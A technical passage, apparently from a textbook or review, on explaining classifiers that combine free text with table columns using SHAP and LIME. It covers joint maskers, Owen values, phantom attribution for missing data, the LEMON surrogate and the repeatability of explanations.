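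Removing a label may well change the model's prediction, so these scores aren't necessarily wrong about the model. But every film reaches the model with its labels, so the scores can't explain why one film's prediction differs from another's. If the masker drew labels from background rows, as it does column values, it would replace each label with itself and give it a score of zero.

### Masking first, formatting afterwards

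Burton and Al Moubayed's joint masker avoids both problems by working on the separate fields before anything joins them into a string. For each set of units the procedure is:

1. The explainer chooses which text tokens and which columns to keep.
2. The masker puts mask tokens in place of the absent text tokens and takes the absent columns from the background rows. With 100 rows, this produces 100 altered applications.
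3. A small wrapper program puts each altered application into the format the model expects.
4. The explainer averages the 100 outputs and uses the result as v(S).

For an all-text model, step 3 writes out the whole row with its column labels, so every column keeps its label and a complete value. For a weighted average of two models, step 3 sends the text to one model and the columns to the other. Only the wrapper depends on how the model is built, so the same units and background rows can be used in every case.

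The masker for each word or column still depends on whether the developer classed the field as text or tabular. In a later study of veterinary records, the developers treated columns with more than 30 different values, such as breed, as text. The score for breed therefore reflects how the prediction changes when the breed is hidden, while the score for age reflects how it changes when the animal's age is replaced with the ages of other animals.

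### Owen values and the partition explainer

An input with 80 tokens and columns in total has 2⁸⁰ possible subsets, so Burton and Al Moubayed use SHAP's partition explainer, which evaluates far fewer. It arranges the tokens and columns in a tree. Neighbouring tokens join first, preferably within a word and not across punctuation, and columns join according to how strongly they correlate. The joint masker builds one tree for the text and one for the columns and connects them only at the top, so no group below that level mixes words with columns.

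The scores this produces are Owen values. Unlike Shapley values, they average only over the orders in which the members of each group come one after another. At the top of this tree there are just two groups, the text and the columns, so the text's total is

$$\phi_{\text{text}}=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{text})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{all})-v(\text{columns})\bigr]$$

Grouping the words removes a problem caused by splitting the note. When C and the three words "lost", "my" and "job" were four separate units, C's Shapley value was 0.15 if each word was enough alone and 0.45 if the model needed all three. Owen values give C 0.30 in both cases, because C comes either before all the words or after all of them, so fragments such as "my job" no longer affect how much credit the table gets. Scores can also be added up within any group in the tree, since they sum to what the group would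 have got as a single unit.

The drawback is that the tree now affects the scores within each group. Suppose it joins "my" and "job" first and then adds "lost". In both versions of the model, "lost" gets 0.15 while "my" and "job" get 0.075 each, although the model treats all three words alike. Owen values of this kind do not satisfy the symmetry axiom for units at different places in the tree, so a word scoring twice as much as the word beside it is weak evidence that the model relies on it more.

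### The cost in model calls, and where TreeSHAP applies

For a note of 64 tokens and a row of 16 columns, each with a balanced tree, splitting the note all the way down takes 2,730 sets of tokens. The explainer uses each set twice, once with the columns present and once with them absent. Splitting the columns takes 170 sets, which are also used twice. With the four sets at the top, the total is 5,804, and combining each with 100 background rows gives 580,400 altered applications. The 100 copies are identical whenever all the columns are kept, so a program that skips duplicates needs about 310,000 model calls. At 3.8 milliseconds per call, the time the diabetes readmission system took to encode a note, one explanation would take about 20 minutes.

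That figure is for an all-text model, where every change to a column also changes the language model's input. In the other builds, the language model takes only the note as input, so a program can run it once on each of the 2,732 masked versions of the note, which takes about ten seconds at the same speed, and reuse the stored results for every background row. The remaining calls are to table models or final layers, which are much faster. If even this takes too much computing time, an analyst can stop splitting early and score whole clauses.

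TreeSHAP, which *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes as efficient and exact for tree-based models, can speed up part of the computation. It is most useful when the mixed classifier takes a weighted average of the outputs of a text model and a tree-based table model, because the analyst can then explain the two models separately. If the classifier averages probabilities, TreeSHAP has to explain the table model's probability rather than its log-odds.

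If the final model in a stacked model is tree-based, TreeSHAP can score its inputs, but it treats the text model's prediction as one input and cannot divide that score among the words. It also credits a column only for its direct effect on the final model, and includes the column's effect through the table model in the score for the table model's prediction. In a pipeline that adds text vectors to the table, TreeSHAP gives exact scores for the vector dimensions, but those dimensions have no readable meaning. TreeSHAP does not apply to a language model that takes both the text and the columns as text.

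### Changing the masker and changing the model

Burton and Al Moubayed took their nine datasets from Shi and colleagues' collection, with training sets of 800 films to 100,000 online comments. On each dataset they used four language models and five ways of combining text with columns: three weighted averages, a stacked model and an all-text model. They also explained the all-text models a second time with the text-only masker. This made 216 combinations, of which they dropped 17 because the model performed much worse than others on the same data. For example, the stacked classifiers of wine varieties were right 2% to 8% of the time, while other classifiers on the same data were right about 80% of the time. For each dataset, they used the same test rows and the same 100 background rows for the joint masker throughout.

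When only the masker changed, and the all-text model and test rows stayed the same, the average Kendall's τ between the two rankings of the fields was 0.46. The whole difference between the rankings therefore comes from the explainer. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.46 means that about 27% of pairs of fields were in opposite orders in the two rankings.

The average of 0.25 between all-text and stacked models is lower, but those models may really use different inputs. Burton and Al Moubayed suggest that stacked models rely more on the table because they receive every column twice. Separately, Shi and colleagues found on two datasets that their joined network relied less on the table columns, and that models with stronger text components tended to rely more on the text.

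The choice of masker also changes how important the text appears relative to the columns. For each row, Burton and Al Moubayed subtracted the median importance of the columns from the median importance of the text fields. They took the median of this difference over the 100 rows, then averaged those medians over datasets and language models.

| Model and masker | Average gap (text minus columns) |
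|---|---|
| All-text, text-only masker | 0.08 |
| All-text, joint masker | 0.15 |
| Weighted average, text weight 0.25 | −0.03 |
| Weighted average, text weight 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Weighted average, text weight 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Stacked | −0.06 |

Burton and Al Moubayed conclude that all-text models favour text, but the averages hide large differences between models, which they report in *Supplementary Information*. With the joint masker, the gap for all-text models was between 0.28 and 0.77 on the film data and between −0.38 and −0.64 on product reviews. The effect of the masker varied as much. For a BERT model that detects fake job postings, the gap was 0.02 with the text-only masker and 0.69 with the joint one. An analyst would conclude from the first result that the model weighs text and columns about equally, and from the second that text dominates. On the film data with another language model,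 the joint masker gave the smaller gap (0.28 against 0.51), so the text-only masker's error has no consistent direction that an analyst could correct for.

Burton and Al Moubayed also report that the combination method explains 26% to 63% of the variation in this gap, depending on the dataset, while the language model explains only 5% to 32%. But they count the text-only masker as a sixth combination method, so the 26% to 63% range includes effects of the explainer as well as differences between models.

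### The consistency test

To compare the quality of the two maskers, Burton and Al Moubayed trained the same all-text model four times on the job postings, changing only the random seed. They used each masker to explain each model's predictions on 1,000 test postings. For each pair of models, they trained a linear classifier to predict from the SHAP values which model produced them. The consistency score is 1 minus the average of 2|a − 0.5| over the six pairs, where a is the classifier's accuracy. It equals 1 when the classifiers for all six pairs have chance accuracy (0.5).

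The joint masker scored 0.853 and the text-only masker 0.659, which correspond to average accuracies of about 57% and 67%, so explanations from the joint masker depended less on the seed. This result comes from one dataset, one language model and four training runs, and the score doesn't measure faithfulness. If two seeds produce models that rely on different words, faithful explanations of them should be distinguishable, yet an explainer that returned the same scores for every model would get a perfect 1. The better argument for the joint masker is that it never gives the model a film with only part of a number masked.

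### Words against columns in veterinary records

In *Explainable text-tabular models for predicting mortality risk in companion animals*, Burton, Farrell and colleagues (2024) applied the joint masker to records from a network of veterinary practices in the United Kingdom. Their classifiers use the vet's note, the animal's age, breed and other details, and counts of past diagnoses by type to predict whether the animal will die within 28 days of a consultation. They built ten models, combining each of two language models with the same five combination methods, and explained each model's predictions on 1,000 test records. The language models were ordinary BERT and PetBERT, which had further training on 500 million tokens of veterinary notes.

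The best model averaged the predictions of PetBERT and the table model with equal weight. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.844, compared with 0.811 for PetBERT on the text fields alone and 0.802 for the table model alone. In this model, the note as a whole usually mattered more than age, with a median difference in importance of 0.13. But when Burton and colleagues ranked single phrases and column values by how strongly they pushed the prediction, the top 100 towards survival were all low ages, and 89 of the top 100 towards death were high ages.

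These results are compatible because age is one unit, while the note's credit is spread over many phrases, few of which can match age on their own. A reader who saw only the list of top phrases and values would conclude that the model mostly ignores the note. Burton and colleagues point out that the joint masker lets us compare words with column values directly. Both scores are in the same units of output, but the comparison still depends on how finely the explainer divides the text.

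When PetBERT replaced BERT, the rank correlation (τ) between the two versions' field rankings averaged about 0.8 for the weighted averages, which share a table model, but only 0.37 for the all-text build. Both all-text models relied almost entirely on age and the note, and the other fields had very small scores. τ gives a swap between two negligible fields the same weight as a swap at the top, so the low figure doesn't show that the two models disagree about which fields matter.

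A medically sensible score can easily be mistaken for an explanation, as one of Burton and colleagues' examples shows. A note contained "SCC L", short for a squamous cell carcinoma on the left ear. PetBERT's score for this phrase pointed towards death and BERT's towards survival. Burton and colleagues call this the critical difference between the models, and say that PetBERT predicted the outcome correctly and BERT did not. But by their account the animal survived, so each model's score for "SCC L" pointed away from what that model predicted. The phrase therefore cannot explain why the predictions differed, though PetBERT's score is still reasonable evidence that the model had learned the abbreviation.

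Burton and colleagues also warn that both SHAP and the language models take a lot of computation, which could rule out using them on larger datasets or during a consultation.

### When the note or a column is really missing

So far, "absent" has meant that the explainer hides a unit whose value it knows. Real applicants also leave fields blank. The pipeline then has to put something in the field before the model can run, and SHAP can give that filler a score as though the applicant had supplied it. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, calls this phantom attribution. If M is the set of data types missing for a patient and there are K types in all, the phantom attribution mass is

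$$\text{PAM}=\frac{\sum_{k\in M}|\phi_k|}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}|\phi_k|}$$

which is the share of all credit, ignoring signs, that goes to data nobody collected.

Kamalov's model predicts whether a patient with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. It uses six types of data: MRI brain scans, amyloid PET scans (which detect a protein linked to the disease), spinal fluid tests, a genetic marker, cognitive tests and demographics. For 307 patients with complete records, he removed every possible combination of the first four, which gives 15 patterns of missing data. Since he knew the true values, he could restore them and see how the prediction changed. He treated each data type as one unit, which gives only 64 possible subsets, so he computed exact Shapley values.

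He compared five ways of handling a missing test. Three fill in values: the average from the training data, a series of plausible values estimated from the patient's other results, or the average along with a flag that marks the test as missing. The other two replace the test with a placeholder vector learned in training, or leave it out of the network's input.

| Handling of the missing test | PAM, background rows as reference | PAM, average patient as reference |
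|---|---|---|
| Average value | 17.8% | 0% |
| Several plausible values | 22.6% | 20.7% |
| Average value and flag | 11.7% | 11.8% |
| Learned placeholder | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| Left out | 13.1% | 19.0% |

With background rows as the reference, 12% to 23% of the credit went to tests that the model had no results for. When all four tests were missing, the share rose to between 28% and 45%. The five methods predicted about equally well, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

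The zero in the last column shows how much the reference matters. When the filler and the reference are both the training average, SHAP replaces the filler with an identical value, so the score must be zero. The same model has a phantom share of 17.8% against background rows. Kamalov recommends background rows as the default and says that a figure for phantom attribution is meaningless unless its reference is stated.

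Some of this credit may be legitimate. A model can learn that doctors order a test less often for certain patients, which makes a missing test informative. *Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis* records a laboratory test as −1 in any month when nobody performed it, so a high score for that −1 could reflect the decision not to test. Kamalov acknowledges that his measure combines this kind of credit with credit for invented values, and that he can't separate the two with his data. In both cases the score may be faithful to the model, but it is a mistake to read it as evidence about a test result.

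Kamalov's data contained no free text, so extending his idea of phantom attribution to an empty loan note is an inference. If the pipeline writes "no note provided" into an empty field, the joint masker will handle those words as if the applicant had written them, and SHAP will give them scores. If the field stays empty, there are no tokens to score. The empty note is then part of every altered copy, including the one that sets the base value, so any effect it has on the predicted risk is included in the base value and doesn't appear as a bar on the chart. SHAP could score the absence of a note if the developers trained the model with a column that records whether a note is present. A blank "employed" field that the pipeline fills with "yes" is closer to what Kamalov studied, and a chart should label it "not given" rather than "employed = yes".

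### Written reports based on the scores

Kamalov also had language models turn the scores into short reports for a doctor. Three small open-weight models and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote 51,200 reports under four sets of instructions. When the instructions did not mention missing tests, the open-weight models acknowledged 48% of them. Naming the missing tests in the prompt raised this to 88% and reduced the share of claims that cited a missing test as evidence from about 2% to 0.1%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged 90% without being told.

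Statements about whether a missing test would change the prediction were much less reliable. Under the three sets of instructions that involved no checking, the open-weight models got 27% to 41% of them right. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 17% and 6% right when it wrote free prose, and 82% when it filled in a template. The scores don't contain the answer, because a filler's Shapley value doesn't measure how a real result would change the prediction. When a program compared each statement with the actual prediction with the test restored, and sent wrong statements back for revision, accuracy rose to 69% for the open-weight models and 99.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. That check requires the test's true value, which a clinic doesn't have if nobody has done the test, so a program there could only try hypothetical results.

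Checking did not fix errors about direction, such as describing a factor as raising the risk when its score was negative, because the program failed to detect most of them. Between 12% and 14% of the open-weight models' claims about direction were wrong under all four sets of instructions. The smallest model made the most errors, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made almost none. Other language models judged these errors, and their agreement with doctor-approved annotations was measured on only 24 reports. Asking for missing tests by name also led some of the small models to report missing tests when the record was complete. This error disappeared when they had to fill in a template.

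Kamalov estimates that the odds of a claim citing a missing test as evidence double as the phantom share of attribution goes from 0 to 1, and he therefore describes lower phantom attribution as a prerequisite for faithful reports. Switching from the worst of the five methods to the best lowers that share by about 0.11, which on his estimate reduces the odds by only about 7%. Naming the missing tests in the prompt cut them by more than 95%, so a developer with time for only one change would do better to start with the prompt.

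## Fitting LIME over words and columns together

SHAP can score words and columns together because the joint masker hides both in the same altered copy. The standard LIME library has no equivalent. It provides separate explainers for tables and text, which differ in how they alter the input and measure distance from the original.

### How LIME explains a table

Garreau and von Luxburg analysed the table explainer's default settings mathematically in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020). Their account and the documentation of the LIME library give these steps:

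1. LIME splits each continuous column at its quartiles, so each of the four bins holds a quarter of the training rows.
2. To make an altered copy, it picks a bin at random for each column and draws a value from a bell curve fitted to that bin and cut off at its edges. For a categorical column, it draws a category according to how common each one is in the training data.
3. The mask entry for a column is 1 if the copy's value falls in the same bin or category as the applicant's, and 0 otherwise.
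4. LIME weights each copy by exp(−k/(2ν²)), where k is the number of zeros in the mask and ν is the kernel width. With M columns, the default width is 0.75√M. (Garreau and von Luxburg write it as √(0.75M), which is about 15% larger.)
5. LIME selects up to ten units and fits a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large slopes, to 5,000 copies. With that many copies, the penalty has almost no effect.

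At the default width, a copy that differs from the applicant in every column still gets a weight of 0.41, however many columns there are. With ten continuous columns, a random copy matches the applicant's bin in all ten only about once in a million draws. The 5,000 copies are therefore spread across the range of the training data, and the explanation is less local than LIME's name suggests.

The copies also depend only on which bins the applicant's values fall in. Two applicants whose values fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model gives them different scores. A small rise in income that crosses a quartile can change the explanation sharply. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest using finer bins, or none, when the exact value matters.

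### What the table slopes recover

Suppose the model is linear, and column j has coefficient λⱼ. With enough copies, LIME's slope for that column is

$$\beta_j=\lambda_j\Bigl(m_{j,\text{own}}-\frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{b\neq\text{own}}m_{j,b}\Bigr)$$

where p is the number of bins and m is the average sampled value in a bin. The slope is the coefficient multiplied by the gap between the applicant's own bin and the average of the others.

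For example, suppose the risk falls by 0.02 for each year at the current address, and the four bins average 1, 3, 6 and 14 years. LIME gives an applicant in the top bin −0.02 × (14 − 3.33), or about −0.21. It gives everyone in the third bin exactly zero, because the other three bins also average 6 years. SHAP also gives zero to an applicant with 6 years, the overall average, but it gives −0.04 to one in the same bin with 8 years. A zero slope in LIME is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores a column. Garreau and von Luxburg do prove the converse, that a column the model ignores gets a slope of zero, up to sampling noise.

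Changing the number of bins can have the same effect. Garreau and von Luxburg used LIME to explain a linear model of ten evenly distributed columns at a point near the middle of the data. The model's slopes were clearly visible in the explanation with four bins, but with five bins the explanation's weights were all close to zero.

The kernel width has no effect on these slopes when the model is linear, although some widths did cancel a linear coefficient in the simplified version of LIME that Garreau and von Luxburg studied earlier. For other models, the width can change a slope's sign. Garreau and von Luxburg show this for a non-linear model of wine quality, where some width between those that give positive and negative slopes must give a slope of exactly zero.

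A two-unit example shows how this happens. Suppose "employed = no" lowers the loan score by 0.1 when "lost my job" is in the note, and raises it by 0.4 when the phrase is absent. If LIME uses each of the four masks once, and each removal multiplies a copy's weight by r, then C's slope is

$$\frac{-0.1+0.4\,r}{1+r}$$

This is 0.15 when all copies have equal weight, zero when r is ¼, and negative below that. C affects the output in both situations, and the width only sets how LIME averages the two effects. ELI5, another implementation of LIME, warns in its documentation that neighbourhoods of different sizes can give opposite explanations. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend wide kernels because all slopes shrink to zero as the width does, and they consider the default satisfactory. The drawback of a wide kernel is that the explanation covers a larger region.

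This matters for tree-based table models, which many mixed classifiers contain. Suppose a tree outputs 0.8 for applicants in both the lowest income quartile and the highest debt quartile, and 0.2 for everyone else. An applicant with low income and low debt would score 0.2 at any income. With equal weights, LIME still gives "low income" a slope of +0.15, because low income raises the score in copies with high debt. Garreau and von Luxburg call such slopes artefacts.

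### How LIME explains a text

The text explainer treats each distinct word as a unit and deletes every occurrence of it at once. For a note with d distinct words, it draws a number s between 1 and d, with all values equally likely, and then deletes s words at random. It measures the cosine distance between the mask and a row of ones, which comes to 1 − √(1 − s/d). The weight is

$$\pi=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\bigl(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\bigr)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

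with ν = 0.25 by default. (The documentation gives the width as 25, because the code multiplies the distance by 100.) The weight depends only on the share of words deleted. It is 0.98 when a tenth of the words are gone, 0.50 when half are, and 0.0003 when none are left.

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) derives LIME's slopes for models that use TF-IDF, which scores a word higher the more often it occurs in the document and the rarer it is elsewhere. For a linear model on these scores, a word's slope is about 1.36 times its coefficient times its TF-IDF score. The factor is above 1 because the scores are rescaled to a fixed total length, so deleting other words raises the scores of those that remain. The derivation assumes a very wide kernel, but the formula matched 100 runs at the default width on a text of 29 distinct words. For simple decision trees that check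 for certain words, LIME gave those words large slopes and the rest slopes near zero.

The width matters here too. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the slope for the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width.

Their guarantee that the slopes settle down is also of little use for long notes, because the number of copies it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words. For 200 distinct words at the default width, that is more than 10⁹⁰ copies, ignoring constants. The bound is clearly far too high, since 5,000 copies were enough in their tests on texts of about 30 words, but the paper doesn't show that 5,000 are enough for 200.

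TF-IDF ignores word order, so these results don't cover a mixed classifier that contains a language model. For classifiers that use word order, LIME's documentation describes a setting that treats each occurrence of a word separately. With this setting, the explainer replaces removed words with an invented filler word that is unlikely to have appeared in a language model's training data. The analyst can supply the model's own mask token instead.

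### Why two separate explanations fall short

Running the table explainer with the note fixed, and then the text explainer with the columns fixed, can miss inputs that affect a mixed classifier's output. In the "either is enough" loan model, changing C alone or deleting T alone leaves the output at 0.8, so both slopes are zero and neither explanation shows that unemployment matters.

If the model raises the score only when both signs are present, separate explainers overstate their combined effect instead. Each explainer gives its own unit 0.6, for a total of 1.2, but the score rose by only 0.6.

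Separate LIME runs on the words and the columns work for a weighted average of a text model and a table model, as they do with SHAP. Both theory papers show that LIME's slopes for a sum of models equal the sums of its slopes for the individual models, provided that LIME fits all the units rather than selecting a few. The other three builds need copies of the input in which words and columns change together.

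Merging the two procedures requires several decisions because their defaults conflict. The text explainer deletes about half the words on average, while the table explainer moves about three quarters of the continuous columns to another bin. A zero in the text mask means the word is gone, but in the table mask it means the column has a value from elsewhere in the data. The kernels also weight samples very differently. A row with every column changed keeps a weight of 0.41, while a note with every word deleted has a weight of 0.0003.

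The simplest joint distance is the Hamming distance, the share of all units that differ from the original. An application with a 200-word note and 10 columns has 210 units if each word is scored separately. Replacing all 10 columns gives a distance of 0.048, while deleting an 11-word sentence from the note gives 0.052, so the application with every column replaced counts as closer to the original.

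If each unit has an even chance of being removed or replaced, the number of removed words has a variance of 50 and the number of replaced columns has a variance of 2.5. The words therefore account for 95% of the variation in distance, and the columns barely affect which copies count as near.

### LEMON's joint surrogate

LEMON, which Qin and colleagues published in February 2026, fits a single surrogate across several data types. The analyst chooses the units and their replacements. For each copy of the input, LEMON draws one mask across all the units, so words and columns can be replaced together, and runs the model once. It can explain a score such as the log-odds, which is often closer to linear than a probability.

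For each data type m, LEMON computes dₘ, the share of that type's units that the mask changes. It combines these shares as

$$D(z)=\sum_{m}\alpha_m\frac{d_m(z)}{\mathrm{IQR}_m},\qquad \pi(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

IQRₘ is the interquartile range of dₘ over the sampled copies, the width of the middle half of its values. The weights αₘ are equal by default, and σ is the median of D. (The full formula adds small constants to avoid division by zero.)

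The scaling treats words and columns less equally than it appears to. If each unit again has an even chance of being removed, the middle half of copies lose between 95 and 105 of the 200 words, an interquartile range of 0.05 in the share removed. For columns, the middle half lose between 4 and 6 of the 10, a range of 0.2. After dividing by these ranges, removing one column counts as much as removing five words. In a plain average of the two shares, it would count as much as removing twenty.

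| Altered copy | Hamming distance | Average of the two shares | LEMON's D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 columns replaced, note intact | 0.048 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 11 words removed, columns intact | 0.052 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| 100 words removed, columns intact | 0.48 | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| 100 words removed, 5 columns replaced | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6.25 |

LEMON corrects the worst fault of the Hamming distance, since replacing the whole row now counts far more than deleting 11 words. But deleting half the note still counts twice as much as replacing the whole row. The scaling makes words and columns contribute about equally to the variation in D between random copies.

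LEMON then fits the surrogate with a sparse group lasso, a regression that can set single slopes, or all the slopes of one data type, to zero:

$$\min_{\beta_0,\beta}\ \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i\bigl(y_i-\beta_0-z_i^{\top}\beta\bigr)^2+\lambda(1-\rho)\sum_m\tau_m\lVert\beta_{g_m}\rVert_2+\lambda\rho\lVert\beta\rVert_1$$

The first term is LIME's weighted squared error over N copies. The second penalises the length of each data type's vector of slopes, so a type that explains little drops out. The third penalises every slope separately, which removes minor words or columns within a type. λ sets the total penalty, and ρ divides it between the second and third terms. The factor τₘ grows with the square root of the number of units in each type. That square root is about 14 for the note and 3 for the row. τₘ also allows for how much each type's mask entries vary. Qin and colleagues set ρ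 to 0.9 in their tests on image questions, so most of the penalty fell on single slopes.

These penalties pull slopes towards zero, and the theorems about LIME's default regression do not cover them. Qin and colleagues include an option to refit the surviving units to reduce this shrinkage. LEMON also standardises the mask entries before fitting, so a slope does not directly give the change in output from removing a unit.

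A unit's score is the absolute value of its slope, and a data type's score is the length of its slope vector. For the clinical test, Qin and colleagues also report each type's share of the summed absolute slopes. The two measures can rank the types differently. For example, if the text has 200 words with slopes of 0.01 each and the table has one column with a slope of 0.2, the text scores lower by length (0.14 against 0.2) but has 91% of the summed absolute slopes.

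### Tests of LEMON

Qin and colleagues used questions about photographs to test LEMON on CLIP and LXMERT, two models that take an image and text. They compared it with MM-SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for such models, and DIME, which applies LIME separately to each data type's contribution and to the interaction between data types.

| Model | Method | Average model calls | Seconds per explanation |
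|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | LEMON | 2,714 | 7.5 |
| CLIP | MM-SHAP | 96,030 | 9.8 |
| CLIP | DIME | 180,857 | 61.3 |
| LXMERT | LEMON | 5,126 | 20.6 |
| LXMERT | MM-SHAP | 103,622 | 30.7 |
| LXMERT | DIME | 263,610 | 42.6 |

The headline figure of 35 to 67 times fewer model calls is for CLIP. For LXMERT, it works out at 20 to 51 times fewer. Qin and colleagues also report that LEMON ran 2 to 8 times faster than DIME, but it was only 1.3 to 1.5 times faster than MM-SHAP.

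The reported call counts may be running totals rather than counts per explanation. LEMON used 800 altered copies per explanation, so 2,714 calls is hard to account for. In every row of the table, the standard deviation is about 0.57 times the mean, as it would be for a running total that grows by the same amount with each example. If the counts are running totals over about 200 examples, LEMON made about 27 calls per CLIP explanation, each presumably handling a batch of copies. The ratios between the methods' call counts would then be fair only if the software counted every method's calls in the same way. This is an inference from the figures, but it would explain why LEMON made far fewer calls than MM-SHAP but saved comparatively little time.

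LEMON scored close to DIME and better than MM-SHAP for both CLIP and LXMERT on a test that removes the highest-ranked units. Its rankings varied more from run to run than those of the most stable other method, DIME for CLIP and MM-SHAP for LXMERT.

The test closest to a mixed classifier used a medical model that reads a chest X-ray, a short clinical text and a table of vital signs. Qin and colleagues compared LEMON's image scores with areas that radiologists had marked. In 23 of 24 cases, at least one of the eight highest-scoring image regions had at least 10% of its area inside the marked zone. This is a lenient standard. On average, the image accounted for 68% of the summed slopes, the text for 26% and the vital signs for 6%.

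Nobody had marked which words or vital signs should matter, so the test cannot show whether 6% is right. In one explanation of an edema prediction, the word "edema" got nearly all the credit given to the clinical text, and all four vital signs listed scored 0.00. The model may have used the word and not the vital signs, or the penalties may have removed small effects. None of the tests used a model that combined only text and table columns, so the case for using LEMON on a loan model rests on its design and on these results from other kinds of data.

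### What the local R² certifies

Along with the slopes, the LIME library returns an R² score and the surrogate's prediction for the original input. R² measures how closely the surrogate's predictions ŷ match the model's outputs y on the altered copies:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\pi_i\,(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i\pi_i\,(y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where ȳ is the weighted average output. A value of 0.9 means that a sum of separate effects accounts for 90% of the weighted variance in the outputs. For the income and debt tree, R² is only 0.22 with equal weights, so the slopes leave out most of the tree's behaviour on the copies.

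LIME's R² score depends on the kernel as well as the model. In the "either is enough" loan model, R² falls from 0.67 with equal weights to 0.50 when the weight halves with each removal, so a more local fit to the same model gets a worse score. An analyst who picks the kernel width with the highest R² may therefore get the least local explanation.

R² also does not distinguish between the two loan models that SHAP explains identically. With equal sample weights, LIME gives both the same slopes and the same R². Both models output 0.8 for the actual application, but the surrogate predicts 0.65 for the model that needs both signs of unemployment and 0.95 for the other. Comparing the surrogate's prediction with the model's output is a useful extra check, because the original application is only one of thousands of inputs in the fit, and a high R² does not guarantee that the two match on it.

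A surrogate with many units can also score well by chance. An ordinary regression with 210 units and 800 equally weighted copies has an expected R² of about 0.26 even if the outputs are pure noise. With 5,000 copies this falls to 0.04, but a narrow kernel raises it again by giving most of the weight to a few copies. Qin and colleagues measure this concentration with the effective number of samples, (Σπ)²/Σπ². In an optional step that chooses the weights αₘ, they compute R² on copies held out from the fit and penalise settings for which the effective number is too small.

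Even a correctly computed R² can hide errors in the columns' slopes. If the words produce 95% of the variance in the outputs, a surrogate that sets every column's slope to zero can still reach 0.95. To check the columns, an analyst can compute R² on a second set of copies in which only the column values change and the note stays intact. Both scores measure the surrogate's fit to the model on altered inputs, so a close fit on notes with half their words missing is not evidence of a close fit on the notes that applicants write.

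## Checking whether the explanation repeats

An analyst who explains the same loan application twice, with the same model, can get two different charts. KernelSHAP and LIME run the model on a random sample of masks, and SHAP usually also draws its background rows at random. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* gives an extreme example from German Credit, a dataset of loan applications. A neural network put the probability that one applicant was a bad risk at 0.94. Five KernelSHAP runs on that prediction, each with its own 100 background rows, gave these scores:

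| Column | Median score | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

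No two runs had the same top three columns. A lender who ran SHAP once could have told the applicant that existing credits were the second most important reason, although their median score was only 0.004. Explanations for most applicants in this dataset were more stable, and the typical applicant had three columns that reached the top three in at least four of the five runs.

### Four sources of change

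Once the model, application and masker are fixed, each Shapley value is a single number, so if two runs disagree, at least one is wrong. The error arises because KernelSHAP estimates the values from a random sample of masks and the units interact. If the model's output were an exact sum of separate effects, KernelSHAP would find the same scores from any sufficiently varied sample. The partition explainer in Burton and Al Moubayed's method avoids this source of change because it works through the same groups every time.

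Sampling the background rows also adds error if the rows are meant to represent a larger population. In the "either is enough" loan model, C's score is 0.3(1 − q), where q is the share of background rows with "employed = no". If that share is 10% among all applicants, then across random samples of 100 rows, q has a standard deviation of 0.03, and C's score averages 0.27 with a standard deviation of about 0.009. Drawing the rows from another group, such as defaulters, changes the question being asked, so the resulting difference in score is not an error.

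Retraining can produce real differences in the explanation, because the new model may rely on different inputs. The applicant's score came from only one model, and an average of explanations from several retrained models does not explain any one model.

Small edits to the input can also cause real differences in the explanation. If rewording "lost my job" as "was made redundant" lowers the output from 0.8 to 0.5, the SHAP scores have to change too. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves that the smoother a model is, the stronger the guarantee that similar inputs get similar explanations. If the explanation changes but the output doesn't, that still does not show that the explainer is at fault, since the model may respond differently to the altered copies of the two notes.

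### A procedure for repeat runs

To separate these sources, an analyst can change one at a time:

1. Fix the trained model, the application, the units, the masker and the output scale.
2. Run the explainer five to ten times with new masks and new background rows. Record each unit's median score, range and ranks.
3. Repeat the runs with the background rows fixed and new masks, then with the masks fixed and new background rows.
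4. Retrain the model with several random seeds and explain each version using the same masks and background rows.
5. Make small edits to the application that should not matter, check how far the output moves, and compare the change in scores with the spread from step 2.

Step 5 needs that comparison because the scores would have moved somewhat without any edit. (Patel used seed noise in the same way to judge the effect of binning.)

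Step 3 works only if the seeds control the software's randomness. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, the mask seed had no effect when KernelSHAP used only a sample of the masks, so its German Credit runs mix the two kinds of explainer noise. A quick test is to run the explainer twice with identical seeds, which should give identical scores, and then change one seed to see whether the scores change.

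### Measuring the change

Most readers look only at the top few units, so a useful measure is the top-k Jaccard distance. If A and B are the sets of the k highest-ranked units in two runs, ignoring signs, the distance is

$$D(A,B)=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two top-three lists that share two units contain four different units in total, so the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. If they share one unit, they contain five, and the distance is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Lists with the same three units have a distance of 0, even if the order differs, and lists with no units in common have a distance of 1.

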